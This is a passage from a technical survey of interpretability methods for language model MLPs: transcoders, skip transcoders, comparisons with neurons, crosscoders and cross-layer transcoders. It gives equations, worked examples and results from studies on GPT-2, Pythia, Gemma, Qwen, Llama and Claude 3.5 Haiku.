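A clean factorization would be of little use if transcoders were much less accurate or harder to interpret than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues trained both on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, varying λ to get a range of sparsity levels. They then replaced the MLP's output with that of each transcoder or SAE and measured next-token loss on 3.2 million tokens. At equal L0, the transcoders matched or beat the SAEs on all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders, so the SAEs may have been at a disadvantage.

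To compare interpretability, one of the researchers inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. The SAE in this test was trained on the MLP's input, so both encoders received the same vector. The transcoder had an L0 of 44 and the SAE an L0 of 48, and their losses were almost equal.

| Judgment | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
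| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but tied to one token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |

The samples are too small for the difference between 41 and 38 to be meaningful. The last row, which counts a subset of the first, is more suggestive. The SAE had more single-token features, which are easy to label but reveal little about what the layer computes.

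### The "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns higher probability to endings above 37. Hanna and colleagues had earlier traced much of this ability to MLP 10. Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same task with 100 prompts, one for each two-digit starting year, and looked for the transcoder features in MLP 10 whose activations varied most across the prompts.

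Their traces led from these features back through one attention head in layer 9 to first-layer features for two-digit numbers. The same links appeared in the weights alone, which is a good sign because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The leading features were active for starting years in a certain range and raised the probability of the years after it. A few such overlapping features can approximate a comparison between two numbers without explicit subtraction.

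To test whether features describe the circuit more compactly than neurons, the researchers kept only the k features or neurons with the highest variance and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved more of the model's preference for valid years than neurons did. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, because it raised the probability of all years about equally. Without that feature, a few others recovered most of the original performance, although even the full transcoder performed worse than the real MLP. Later researchers used the same task to study cross-layer transcoders.

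The comparison disadvantages neurons more than it may appear to, because high variance across prompts is a poor guide to how much a neuron affects the answer, as the 24th transcoder feature shows. Selecting units by their effect could give a different result.

### Skip transcoders

Many MLPs have a sizable linear part, and a plain transcoder has to build it out of sparse features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a path that handles this part directly:

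ŷ^ℓ = W_dec a^ℓ + W_skip x^ℓ + b_dec

Suppose an MLP computes 2x + ReLU(x − 1) for a single number x. A plain transcoder needs one feature for positive x, another for negative x, and a third for x above 1, so at least one feature is active whenever x is not zero. A skip transcoder with W_skip = 2 needs one feature, which is active only when x exceeds 1.

Skip transcoders reached a lower reconstruction loss than plain ones, and their features were just as interpretable. Paulo and colleagues also found transcoder features significantly more interpretable than those of SAEs trained on the same model and data, a stronger result than the near tie in the 2024 comparison. They used automated ratings, which allow far larger samples than the 50 features one person judged.

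The linear path is active on every token and has no features of its own, so it does not explain the part of the computation it handles. It preserves the factorization, though, because an earlier feature's contribution through an intermediate layer's skip path is a_i × (e_j · W_skip d_i), where the factor in parentheses again depends only on weights. Researchers can therefore use skip transcoders in attribution graphs, and later work scored them there.

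### Many features turn out to be neurons

Arora and colleagues weakened the case for learned features over neurons by selecting neurons according to their estimated effect on the answer. On a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behavior almost perfectly. Earlier studies had often used the coordinates of the MLP's output as their "neuron" baseline, which made circuits about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons themselves.

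Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, then asked what transcoders had learned. They examined 13 open transcoders trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, whose MLPs are gated. A gated neuron computes two values from its input, g and u, and outputs σ(g) × u, where σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When g is large, the output is close to g × u. It is strongly positive mainly when the input aligns with the sum of the neuron's two input weight vectors, and strongly negative mainly when the input aligns with their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore counted each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

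They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, with those of the same neuron. Such matches are too close to be chance. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 signed neurons per layer in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and the best match between a random direction and that many other random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09.

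With the threshold at 0.7, the shares were as follows.

| Model | Neuron features among all features, later half of layers | Among active features, earlier half | Among active features, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
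| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

The first column rises with Gemma model size mainly because larger models have more neurons, while all four transcoders have 262,144 features per layer. The 27B model's 43,008 signed neurons equal 16% of that number, close to the 17.7% in the table. Neuron features make up a much larger share of active features because they are active more than ten times as often as other features.

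A neuron feature is usually a cleaner version of its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, these features were active about a third as often as the matching neurons, and only in contexts where those neurons were also active. Neuron features can also strongly affect the model's behavior. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in addition cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

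Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested whether the remaining features correspond to anything in the MLP by comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features together.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features and TopK sparsity, about 9,800 features reappeared in the second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. In TopK transcoders with 262,144 features, the encoders of other features often stayed close to their random starting directions. The result depends on the training method, though. In JumpReLU transcoders of the same width, about 67,000 features reappeared, but only about 13,000 features matched neurons. Most of the reproducible features therefore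 did not match neurons, and the study does not explain what they were.

The training objective does not fully determine which features a transcoder learns. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Two transcoders can thus fit an MLP equally well with very different features, so a good fit is weak evidence that any particular feature belongs to the model.

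Neurons also performed well as a direct substitute. When the researchers kept only the strongest neurons at each token and passed their output through a trained matrix, the next-token predictions were closer to the model's than those from transcoders, even though the FVU was higher. Some of the variance that transcoders explain must therefore matter little to the final prediction. But the researchers trained the matrix partly on the same KL divergence they used to compare predictions, so a fair comparison would train the transcoders that way too.

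Transcoders keep a clear advantage over neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single neuron and the single transcoder feature that best detected it in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. In another example, the model represented "red" with three neurons that each had other meanings, while the transcoder combined neurons into features specific to the color. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features at their highest activations, but harder to interpret across their full range of activations.

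Other work from late 2026 makes a broader case for neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of signed neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

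That still leaves 320 active neurons per layer at each token, several times the roughly 40 to 50 features that many open transcoders use. The number also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 models the same 2.9% rise in loss and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. The case for transcoders now depends less on neurons being unintelligible than on whether a shorter list of more specific features is worth the risk that some of them are artifacts of the transcoder's training.

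### The same feature in layer after layer

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) relearn a property at every layer that handles it, and better training cannot prevent this. If the MLPs in ten successive layers all strengthen the same property, a traced circuit can contain ten copies of its feature. Each copy can feed every later copy, which makes 45 connections among them and 256 routes from the first copy to the last. A researcher has to recognize that all ten represent the same property before they can read the rest of the graph.

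How much features repeat across layers probably varies. Paulo and colleagues note that SAEs on neighboring layers of the residual stream learn similar features, while those on neighboring MLPs learn mostly different ones. But Ameisen and colleagues, who compared both designs, found that letting a feature write to all later layers greatly simplified their circuits. Merging repeated features could misrepresent the model, though, because it may really be building up the property one layer at a time.

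## Crosscoders and features shared by many layers (late 2024)

Separate SAEs on the residual stream repeat features from layer to layer, just as per-layer transcoders do. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small hypothetical case. Features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers, and two of the MLPs combine them into feature 3, which is present at the last three. One SAE per layer would learn 13 features: five copies each of features 1 and 2, and three copies of feature 3. Three features would be enough to describe the same computation, and most of the connections in the 13-feature graph would only link a feature to its copy at the next layer.

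"Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing" proposed the crosscoder, a sparse model in which one set of features reconstructs the activations of several layers. The paper described the work as preliminary, comparable to results shown at a lab meeting.

### Cross-layer superposition and multi-step computation

In cross-layer superposition, several layers jointly compute or represent one feature. This is possible because layer 6, for example, receives the sum of layer 5's input and output. If layer 6 doesn't use what layer 5 added, the two layers work in parallel even though one comes after the other. Lindsey and colleagues think this would be natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps.

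Suppose the residual stream contains a number x. A neuron in layer 5 computes ReLU(x), a neuron in layer 6 computes ReLU(−x), and both write to the same direction. After layer 6, that direction holds |x|, although each layer computed it for only one sign of x. If x is −2, layer 5 adds 0 and layer 6 adds 2. Deleting layer 5's output would not change what layer 6 adds.

In a multi-step computation, the later layer transforms what the earlier one wrote. If layer 5 turns "Kyoto" into "Japan" and layer 6 turns "Japan" into "yen", deleting layer 5's output also removes "yen". In amplification, layer 5 writes a weak version of a feature, and layer 6 reads it and strengthens it. This computation also has two steps, but activations alone may not distinguish it from parallel work, because in both cases the same feature is present at both layers on the same tokens.

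### One set of activations, a decoder for every layer

A crosscoder computes

a = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc^ℓ h^ℓ + b_enc)

ĥ^ℓ = W_dec^ℓ a + b_dec^ℓ

Each feature has one activation per token, which depends on all the layers together, but its own decoder vector at each layer. Writing d_i^ℓ for the decoder vector of feature i at layer ℓ, the loss is

Σ_ℓ ‖h^ℓ − ĥ^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i a_i Σ_ℓ ‖d_i^ℓ‖

Without the decoder norms in the second term, training could halve every activation, double every decoder vector, and so halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

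A crosscoder feature with activation 2 and decoder norms of 1, 1 and 0.5 at three layers has a penalty of 2 × 2.5 = 5, before multiplying by λ. Three separate SAE features with the same activations and norms would have a total penalty of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Merging them doesn't reduce the penalty, so the crosscoder's loss is comparable with the summed losses of separate SAEs.

An alternative is to treat the three decoder vectors as one long vector, whose norm is √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5, for a penalty of 3. Lindsey and colleagues note that this version gives a better tradeoff between error and the number of active features across the whole model. However, it does less to keep a feature out of layers where it isn't needed. If a feature's decoder vector has norm 1 at one layer, adding a vector of norm 0.1 at another raises the sum of norms by 0.1 but the norm of the long vector by only 0.005. Lindsey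 and colleagues used the sum of norms in all their experiments.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single ordinary SAE on the residual stream vectors of every layer. In this SAE, a feature is the same at two layers if it has the same direction at both, whereas in a crosscoder it is the same if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction changes.

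*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* raises two objections to a joint code. A crosscoder feature has only one activation per token, so a researcher cannot plot how its activation changes across layers. Attention also changes what a position contains. Early layers mostly hold the token and its position, while later layers may hold complex information about the context, so it isn't obvious that one code should describe both.

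### Comparison with separate autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They normalized each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally, and varied the number of features and training steps to find the best setting for each compute budget.

With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs, so the layers must share a good deal of structure. But the SAEs did better for the same training compute, and at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to match them. Every crosscoder feature has an encoder and a decoder at all 18 layers, so it takes as much compute to train as 18 SAE features. Most of that compute is wasted if the feature matters at only three layers.

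The crosscoder's clearest advantage was that it needed fewer active features than the SAEs to describe the whole model at a given error, with the SAEs' L0 summed over layers. Part of this advantage comes from the counting method, because a property present at all 18 layers counts once for the crosscoder and 18 times for the SAEs. But someone tracing a circuit needs shorter descriptions. In principle, researchers could get the same result by training separate SAEs and grouping features that are active on the same tokens. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be hard in practice, partly because SAE training is random and neighboring SAEs may divide up the same property differently.

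The researchers also tried restricting each feature to a window of neighboring layers to save compute. The loss changed steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, and no window size gave an especially good balance between compute and accuracy.

### How features change with depth

The norm of a feature's decoder vector at a layer measures how strongly the feature contributes to that layer's reconstruction. For most features in a random sample of 50, the norm peaked at one layer and fell toward earlier and later layers. Some norms fell suddenly, but many declined gradually and stayed substantial across most or all of the model. Lindsey and colleagues consider this consistent with cross-layer superposition, but also with a feature that one layer produces and the next amplifies.

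The decoder directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they drifted considerably, even where the norm stayed high. A feature's direction would not change if the residual stream only carried it forward. A second experiment suggests that MLPs contribute to the drift. Its crosscoder computed features from the residual stream before an MLP and used them to reconstruct both that state and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those found only before the MLP, those found only in its output, and those found in both. For the shared features, the directions before the MLP and in its output were only weakly related, as if the MLP passed the feature on in a different direction.

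A feature can have a large decoder norm at a layer even if its activation doesn't depend much on that layer. In *fmxcoders* (2026), Demou, Koromilas and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured how much each feature's activation changed. The sum of the eight changes divided by the largest is 8 if every layer matters equally and 1 if only one layer matters. For Pythia-410M, the average was about 2, while the same calculation on decoder norms gave more than 7.

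Demou and colleagues interpret the low score as a failure to learn features that span layers, but the score alone doesn't show this, because a property that persists unchanged through eight layers can be detected from any one of them. Their other results are stronger evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, a language model acting as judge classified only 405 of the 16,384 crosscoder features as meaningful concepts and 6,624 as surface patterns, such as digits or closing brackets. The crosscoder's FVU was 0.22, compared with 0.13 for per-layer SAEs.

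They then tied each feature's weights at different layers together through shared factors, and hid a random 5% of the layer inputs during training, which penalizes features that rely on a single layer. The number of concept features rose to 3,319 and the FVU fell to 0.14. With the same limit of 64 active features, the crosscoder now nearly matched the SAEs, so much of its original weakness came from how it was built and trained. These figures come from one training run per variant.

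### Interactions between shared features

A list of the features present at each layer doesn't explain how an MLP combines them. The neuron ReLU(p + q − 1) from the earlier example responds only when two properties are present together. If such cases are common, researchers cannot treat crosscoder features as independent units whose effects add up.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how far MLPs depart from this ideal, using a crosscoder with 1,536 features trained on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. For each token and neuron, the dominant feature is the active feature that contributes most to the neuron's input. Its share is its fraction of the total contribution, counted in absolute values. If three features contribute 3, 2 and −1, the dominant one has a share of 3/6, or 50%. The average share was 30%. The paper defines the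 interaction as the contributions of the remaining features, weighted by the neuron's effect on the output.

The study then kept only the dominant feature at each neuron and token in a middle layer, which preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. The features that reach a typical neuron therefore have to be considered together.

The measure overstates the interaction, because contributions to a neuron well above its threshold just add together. But the study also used the Shapley–Taylor index, a slower standard measure that separates joint effects from individual ones. Removing features based on that index gave similar results.

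How much the features interact also depends on how the crosscoder was trained. A penalty on the non-dominant contributions raised the dominant share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. With a moderate penalty, the dominant features alone preserved 63% of the recovered performance, up from 10%. A stronger penalty did more harm, halving the performance that the full crosscoder recovered in the middle layer. The penalized crosscoder's features were about as easy to interpret as the original ones. The same model can therefore be described with very different amounts of interaction between features, and a researcher who finds independent features may be seeing an effect of the training penalty. The tradeoff was similar in larger Pythia models. The measure covers only MLPs, not attention or normalization.

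### From acausal to causal crosscoders

The crosscoder described so far is acausal, meaning that it reads the same layers it reconstructs. A feature's activation can depend on layer 17 while its decoder helps reconstruct layer 3, so the feature cannot be a step in explaining how the model computes layer 17. The main variants differ in what a feature reads and what it predicts.

| Variant | A feature reads | It predicts |
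|---|---|---|
| Acausal | the residual stream at every layer | the same states |
| Weakly causal | h^ℓ | h^ℓ and the residual stream at all later layers |
| Strictly causal, on the residual stream | h^ℓ | the residual stream at later layers only |
| Strictly causal, on MLP outputs | x^ℓ | y^ℓ and all later MLP outputs |

Circuits are shorter when each feature reads from only one layer. If a feature at layer 10 responds to what a layer 1 feature writes there, a researcher can trace it directly to layer 1 instead of through eight intermediate copies. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this causal account probably differs from what happens in the model.

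The restriction also meant that weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many features as acausal ones to reach the same loss. They were slightly more compute-efficient than acausal crosscoders and slightly less so than per-layer SAEs. Most of the compute goes to the decoders, so Lindsey and colleagues thought that software that skips inactive features might make these crosscoders more compute-efficient than SAEs.

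### Changing the target to MLP outputs

A weakly causal crosscoder is still trained partly to reconstruct its input, h^ℓ, so it can achieve a low loss by doing that well without modeling any computation. Removing h^ℓ from the targets doesn't fully solve this, because the next state contains a copy of h^ℓ, which makes it look easy to predict, as it did for linear maps. The next state also includes the attention block's output, which depends on information from other tokens that isn't available to the features at this position.

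Predicting only the MLP outputs removes both the copy and the attention output from the target. The model's own residual stream carries the copy forward, and its own attention blocks move information between tokens. What remains is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Lindsey and colleagues had already tried in preliminary experiments:

a^ℓ = φ(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

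Here φ is a sparse activation function such as JumpReLU, and W_dec^(k→ℓ) is the decoder matrix through which the features of layer k write to the MLP output of layer ℓ. In a three-layer model, features from layer 1 write to all three MLP outputs, those from layer 2 to the last two, and those from layer 3 only to the last. If every decoder matrix with k < ℓ is zero, the CLT is a set of per-layer transcoders. The training loss again sums the prediction errors over layers and penalizes active features.

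The new target also changes what it means for a feature to have decoder vectors at many layers. In a crosscoder on the residual stream, a feature needs a decoder vector at every layer where it is present, even if no layer changes it. A CLT feature needs none for layers that merely pass it on, so a large decoder vector at a later layer means the feature helps predict that layer's MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues found that some CLT features write mainly to one or a few layers, some write to all layers through the last, and most fall in between. When a feature from layer 5 also writes to MLP 6, layer 6 may be working in parallel with layer 5 or amplifying what layer 5 wrote. Critics later argued that the CLT hides real intermediate steps because it represents both cases the same way.

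## The cross-layer transcoder and its training objective (March 2025)

Five months after the preliminary experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues published a complete design for the CLT. They trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on 18L, a small 18-layer model that Anthropic uses for research.

### What each feature reads and writes

A CLT has one layer for each MLP in the model, with N features in each layer. 18L has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers. At every token position, the features of layer ℓ compute

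a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

and the CLT predicts that layer's MLP output as

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(ℓ' ≤ ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ'→ℓ) a^ℓ'

Neither equation has a constant term. The first takes the dot product of x^ℓ with each feature's encoder vector and keeps it as the feature's activation only if it exceeds the learned threshold.

A feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for every layer from its own to the last. In a 17-layer CLT, a feature at layer 5 has 13 decoder vectors. The same activation multiplies them all, so a feature's contributions to different layers always keep the same proportions. If the feature is twice as active on one token as on another, its contribution to every layer doubles.

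The model's own MLPs don't necessarily behave this way. For example, the layer-9 MLP might strengthen a property from layer 5 only when attention at layer 8 has brought in certain other information. A layer-5 feature can't depend on that information because it reads the residual stream before the information arrives. Its decoder vector for layer 9 can at best match the average effect, and features that read at layer 9 have to add or subtract the difference.

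### The two terms of the loss

Training minimizes the following quantity, averaged over tokens:

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖D_i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

D_i^ℓ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer ℓ. The researcher chooses the constants λ and c.

The first term is the squared prediction error, summed over layers. A layer whose outputs are ten times as long as another's can contribute a hundred times as much error, so the sum gives more weight to layers with large outputs unless their outputs are rescaled. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rescaled every layer's MLP inputs and outputs to the same average length before training CLTs on the open model Qwen3-8B.

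The second term penalizes feature activity. The product ‖D_i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ is the combined size of everything the feature writes on this token. The function tanh rises almost in proportion to its input near zero and then levels off at 1, and c determines how soon it levels off. A clearly active feature therefore adds about λ to the loss however strong it is, and the whole term is close to λ times the number of active features.

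The tanh penalty avoids the shrinkage that a penalty on the sum of activations causes. The slope of tanh(u) is 1 at u = 0, 0.42 at u = 1 and 0.001 at u = 4, so the penalty pushes weak activations toward zero but has little effect on strong ones.

In February, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that SAEs with a tanh penalty had a better tradeoff between L0 and accuracy, but their features were much harder to interpret. Too many features were active too often, some on more than 10% of the data, and adjusting the penalty didn't help. By August the problem had gone away, which the researchers attributed to other changes in their training method, though they had not tested which ones mattered. Ameisen and colleagues found JumpReLU with a tanh penalty modestly better than the alternatives they tried, but suspect that other combinations would do about as well.

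### A worked example

Take a CLT with two layers and MLP outputs of two numbers each. A layer-1 feature has activation 2 and decoder vectors (1, 0) for layer 1 and (0, 1.5) for layer 2. A layer-2 feature has activation 1 and the decoder vector (0.5, 0). The predictions are

ŷ^1 = 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0)

ŷ^2 = 2 × (0, 1.5) + 1 × (0.5, 0) = (0.5, 3)

If the true output of layer 2 is (0.5, 3.2), the squared error there is 0² + 0.2² = 0.04.

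The layer-1 feature's joined decoder vector is (1, 0, 0, 1.5), with norm √(1 + 2.25) ≈ 1.80. Multiplying this norm by the activation gives 3.61. With c = 1, the feature's penalty is λ tanh(3.61) ≈ 0.9985λ. The layer-2 feature's penalty is λ tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46λ.

A small increase in the first feature's activation would raise its penalty by only 0.005λ per unit, compared with 1.80λ without the tanh. The rate for the weaker second feature is 0.39λ, so the penalty still pushes its activation toward zero. Replacing the first feature with two that each write to one layer would nearly double the penalty, to 1.96λ, so training favors the single feature. Critics later linked this incentive to unfaithful circuits.

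### Learning thresholds and keeping features alive

JumpReLU thresholds are hard to train because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect on a given token but occasionally switches a feature on or off abruptly. The ordinary gradient therefore gives no useful information about how to adjust the threshold. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a workaround in its training recipe for SAEs and crosscoders, which Ameisen and colleagues built on. When a feature's dot product falls within a window around its threshold, the recipe replaces the true gradient with an artificial one. Each threshold starts at about 1.1 and the window has a width of 2, so at first any dot product between 0.1 and 2.1 can move the threshold.

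A second difficulty is that features can die, meaning that they are never active. A dead feature contributes nothing to the prediction, so the squared error provides no gradient to change it. The recipe therefore adds a very small penalty on inactive features, which grows with their distance below the threshold and pushes them back toward activity. The sparsity coefficient λ also starts at zero and rises steadily throughout the run, which gives features time to learn a useful direction before the sparsity penalty is large enough for inactivity to give a lower loss.

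### Training the layers together on the original model's states

In the worked example, the prediction for layer 2 falls short by (0, 0.2). Training could fix this by changing the layer-1 feature's second decoder vector to (0, 1.6) or the layer-2 feature's decoder vector to (0.5, 0.2). The better fix depends on which feature is active on other tokens with the same shortfall, and finding it requires adjusting both layers at once.

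If layer 2 were trained separately, it would have to learn its own feature for the (0, 3) that layer 1 already supplies, as a per-layer transcoder does. Training layer 1 separately could lose features that hardly affect the first MLP's output but matter to many later ones, because such a feature might reduce the error at layer 1 by less than the penalty it adds.

Each encoder in the CLT reads x^ℓ as recorded from an ordinary run of the original model, with all its MLPs in place. The output of a layer-1 feature therefore never reaches the layer-2 features during training, and the layers interact only because their contributions add up in the same predictions. So the CLT is not a deep network, even though its layers are trained jointly.

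Using the original states keeps inputs and targets consistent. If x^2 came from a model in which the CLT had already replaced the first MLP, it would contain the CLT's error, and the recorded y^2 would no longer be the correct output for that input. Using the original states also lets researchers record them in advance and mix tokens from many texts. Ameisen and colleagues stored the activations in files and shuffled them token by token, and results were significantly worse without shuffling.

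Ameisen and colleagues also hope that training the CLT on varied data and requiring it to match the true output at every layer keeps it close to the model's own mechanism. They acknowledge that even a CLT with zero error on its training data could have learned a different function, and that the difference would show only on unfamiliar inputs.

A drawback of training on original states is that when the CLT replaces the MLPs, its inputs include its own earlier errors, which were absent from its training inputs. Even the largest CLT matched 18L's top prediction on only about half of the test prompts when it replaced all the MLPs at once.

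### Results on 18L and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on each model. The last three rows describe the largest run.

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| Training data | pretraining text | pretraining and fine-tuning data |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
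| Normalized error, averaged over layers | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0, summed over layers | 88 | 235 |

The normalized error can be read much like an FVU. An L0 of 88 over 17 layers means that about five of the nearly 600,000 features in each layer are active on a typical token. At that rate, the average feature would be active on about 26,000 of the 3 billion training tokens. Many features must be active far less often, since a few common ones raise the average.

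The Haiku CLT had almost twice the error of the 18L CLT, despite having three times as many features and more than twice as many active at once. Haiku is the more capable model, and Ameisen and colleagues found that its features often represented richer abstractions, so its CLT probably had more to capture. They suggest that some of the remaining error arises because even 30 million features are too few to represent every concept the model has learned.

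Larger CLTs did better on both models. On 18L, the error fell while L0 stayed roughly constant. On Haiku, the error and L0 both fell, but only because the researchers raised the sparsity penalty along with the number of features; otherwise L0 grew. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials at that level had produced interpretable circuits. They also trained larger CLTs for longer, increasing the number of steps slightly more slowly than the number of features, so the gains reflect both size and training time.

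An average over layers can hide large differences between them. When Zhuo and colleagues gave each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B exactly ten active features, the FVU was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Circuits could therefore be least complete in the middle layers, which may matter most to someone tracing a circuit because Ameisen and colleagues found the more abstract features there.

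The sparsity penalty in the original CLT does not limit the number of active features in any one layer, so training can concentrate them in the layers where they reduce the error most. In a JumpReLU CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for comparison, the average number of active features ranged from 1.35 in one layer to 28.49 in another, near the middle of the model. Dividing a summed L0 by the number of layers therefore does not reliably estimate the L0 of any particular layer.

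### How interpretable the features are

Ameisen and colleagues scored interpretability with two tests from the August 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, both of which use a language model as judge. In the sort test, the model receives the texts that most strongly activate each of two features and predicts which feature another text is more likely to activate. A feature with several unrelated meanings scores poorly because the texts that activate it most strongly don't reliably indicate which other texts activate it.

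The contrastive test addresses a different failure, in which a feature that looks like a "flower" feature can be active on one description of a flower but not another. A language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm, the color blue or survivorship bias. The judge then sees the top examples of a feature that is active on only one of the sentences and predicts which one. Random guessing would be right half the time on either test.

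Larger CLTs scored higher on both tests. The researchers also compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and with the model's own neurons, for which they set activations below a threshold to zero and varied the threshold. CLTs did better than PLTs on error, sparsity and both interpretability tests, and both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons.

The way Anthropic chose the tests weakens the evidence from the rise in scores with CLT size. Based on earlier experiments, its researchers assumed that a lower training loss means better features, and they kept the tests whose scores rose as the loss fell. Larger CLTs have lower losses, so their higher scores were expected. Anthropic also warned that the tests measure only one notion of interpretability and probably can't detect small differences between similar methods.

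The comparison with PLTs used equal numbers of features, so the CLT had many more decoder weights. With equal training compute, CLTs were better on some measures and about as good on others. As with crosscoders, part of the advantage in sparsity comes from counting a shared property only once.

The comparison put neurons at a different disadvantage, because it did not compensate for the ones it removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced the poor result on Gemma 3 4B, where keeping only the strongest neurons gave a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1, worse than predicting the mean. Their trained matrix repaired the next-token predictions but left the FVU well above that of transcoders. The learned features therefore do appear to have lower reconstruction error than neurons, but whether they are better substitutes for the MLPs depends on how researchers treat the neurons.

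Individual features can be misinterpreted even when scores are good. Ameisen and colleagues studied two-digit addition, where they could check a feature against every possible problem. From its top examples alone, they had concluded that one feature detects sums ending in 5, but it detects a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit many of the same texts, but detecting those two final digits is an intermediate step toward detecting a sum that ends in 5. Another feature, which they grouped with others for Michael Jordan, is more active on the word "synergy".

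Larger CLTs also divide concepts more finely. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the CLT grew. Each narrow feature may be easy to interpret, but researchers have to combine several by hand to get the general concept, so adding features to reduce the error can make a circuit harder to read.

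### How widely features write across depth

Most features in the CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained write to more than one layer but not to all later ones. Zhuo and colleagues found indirect evidence that features in Qwen3-8B CLTs also write to many layers. In one CLT, they fixed the total at 360 active features per token but let training decide how to divide them among the 36 layers. The last layer received fewer than one on average, compared with ten under an even division. Yet the FVU rose by at most 2.2 percentage points in any layer. Zhuo and colleagues explain that features from earlier layers already supply part of the last layers' outputs.

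Ameisen and colleagues suggest one reason features write to so many layers. In many models, including 18L, the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, and normalization divides by that length before each block reads it. Suppose the length doubles every four layers. A property written with strength 1 at layer 2 would then count for only a quarter as much at layer 10, unless the blocks in between raised its strength to 4. A PLT needs a new feature at each layer that adds strength, while a CLT can do all of this with one feature that has a decoder vector for each layer.

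This growth also complicates comparisons of decoder norms across layers. If later MLPs write longer vectors, a feature needs a longer decoder vector at those layers to have the same relative effect. A norm that rises with depth may therefore reflect only the growth of the residual stream, unless the researcher has rescaled each layer's outputs.

### What the CLT leaves to the original model

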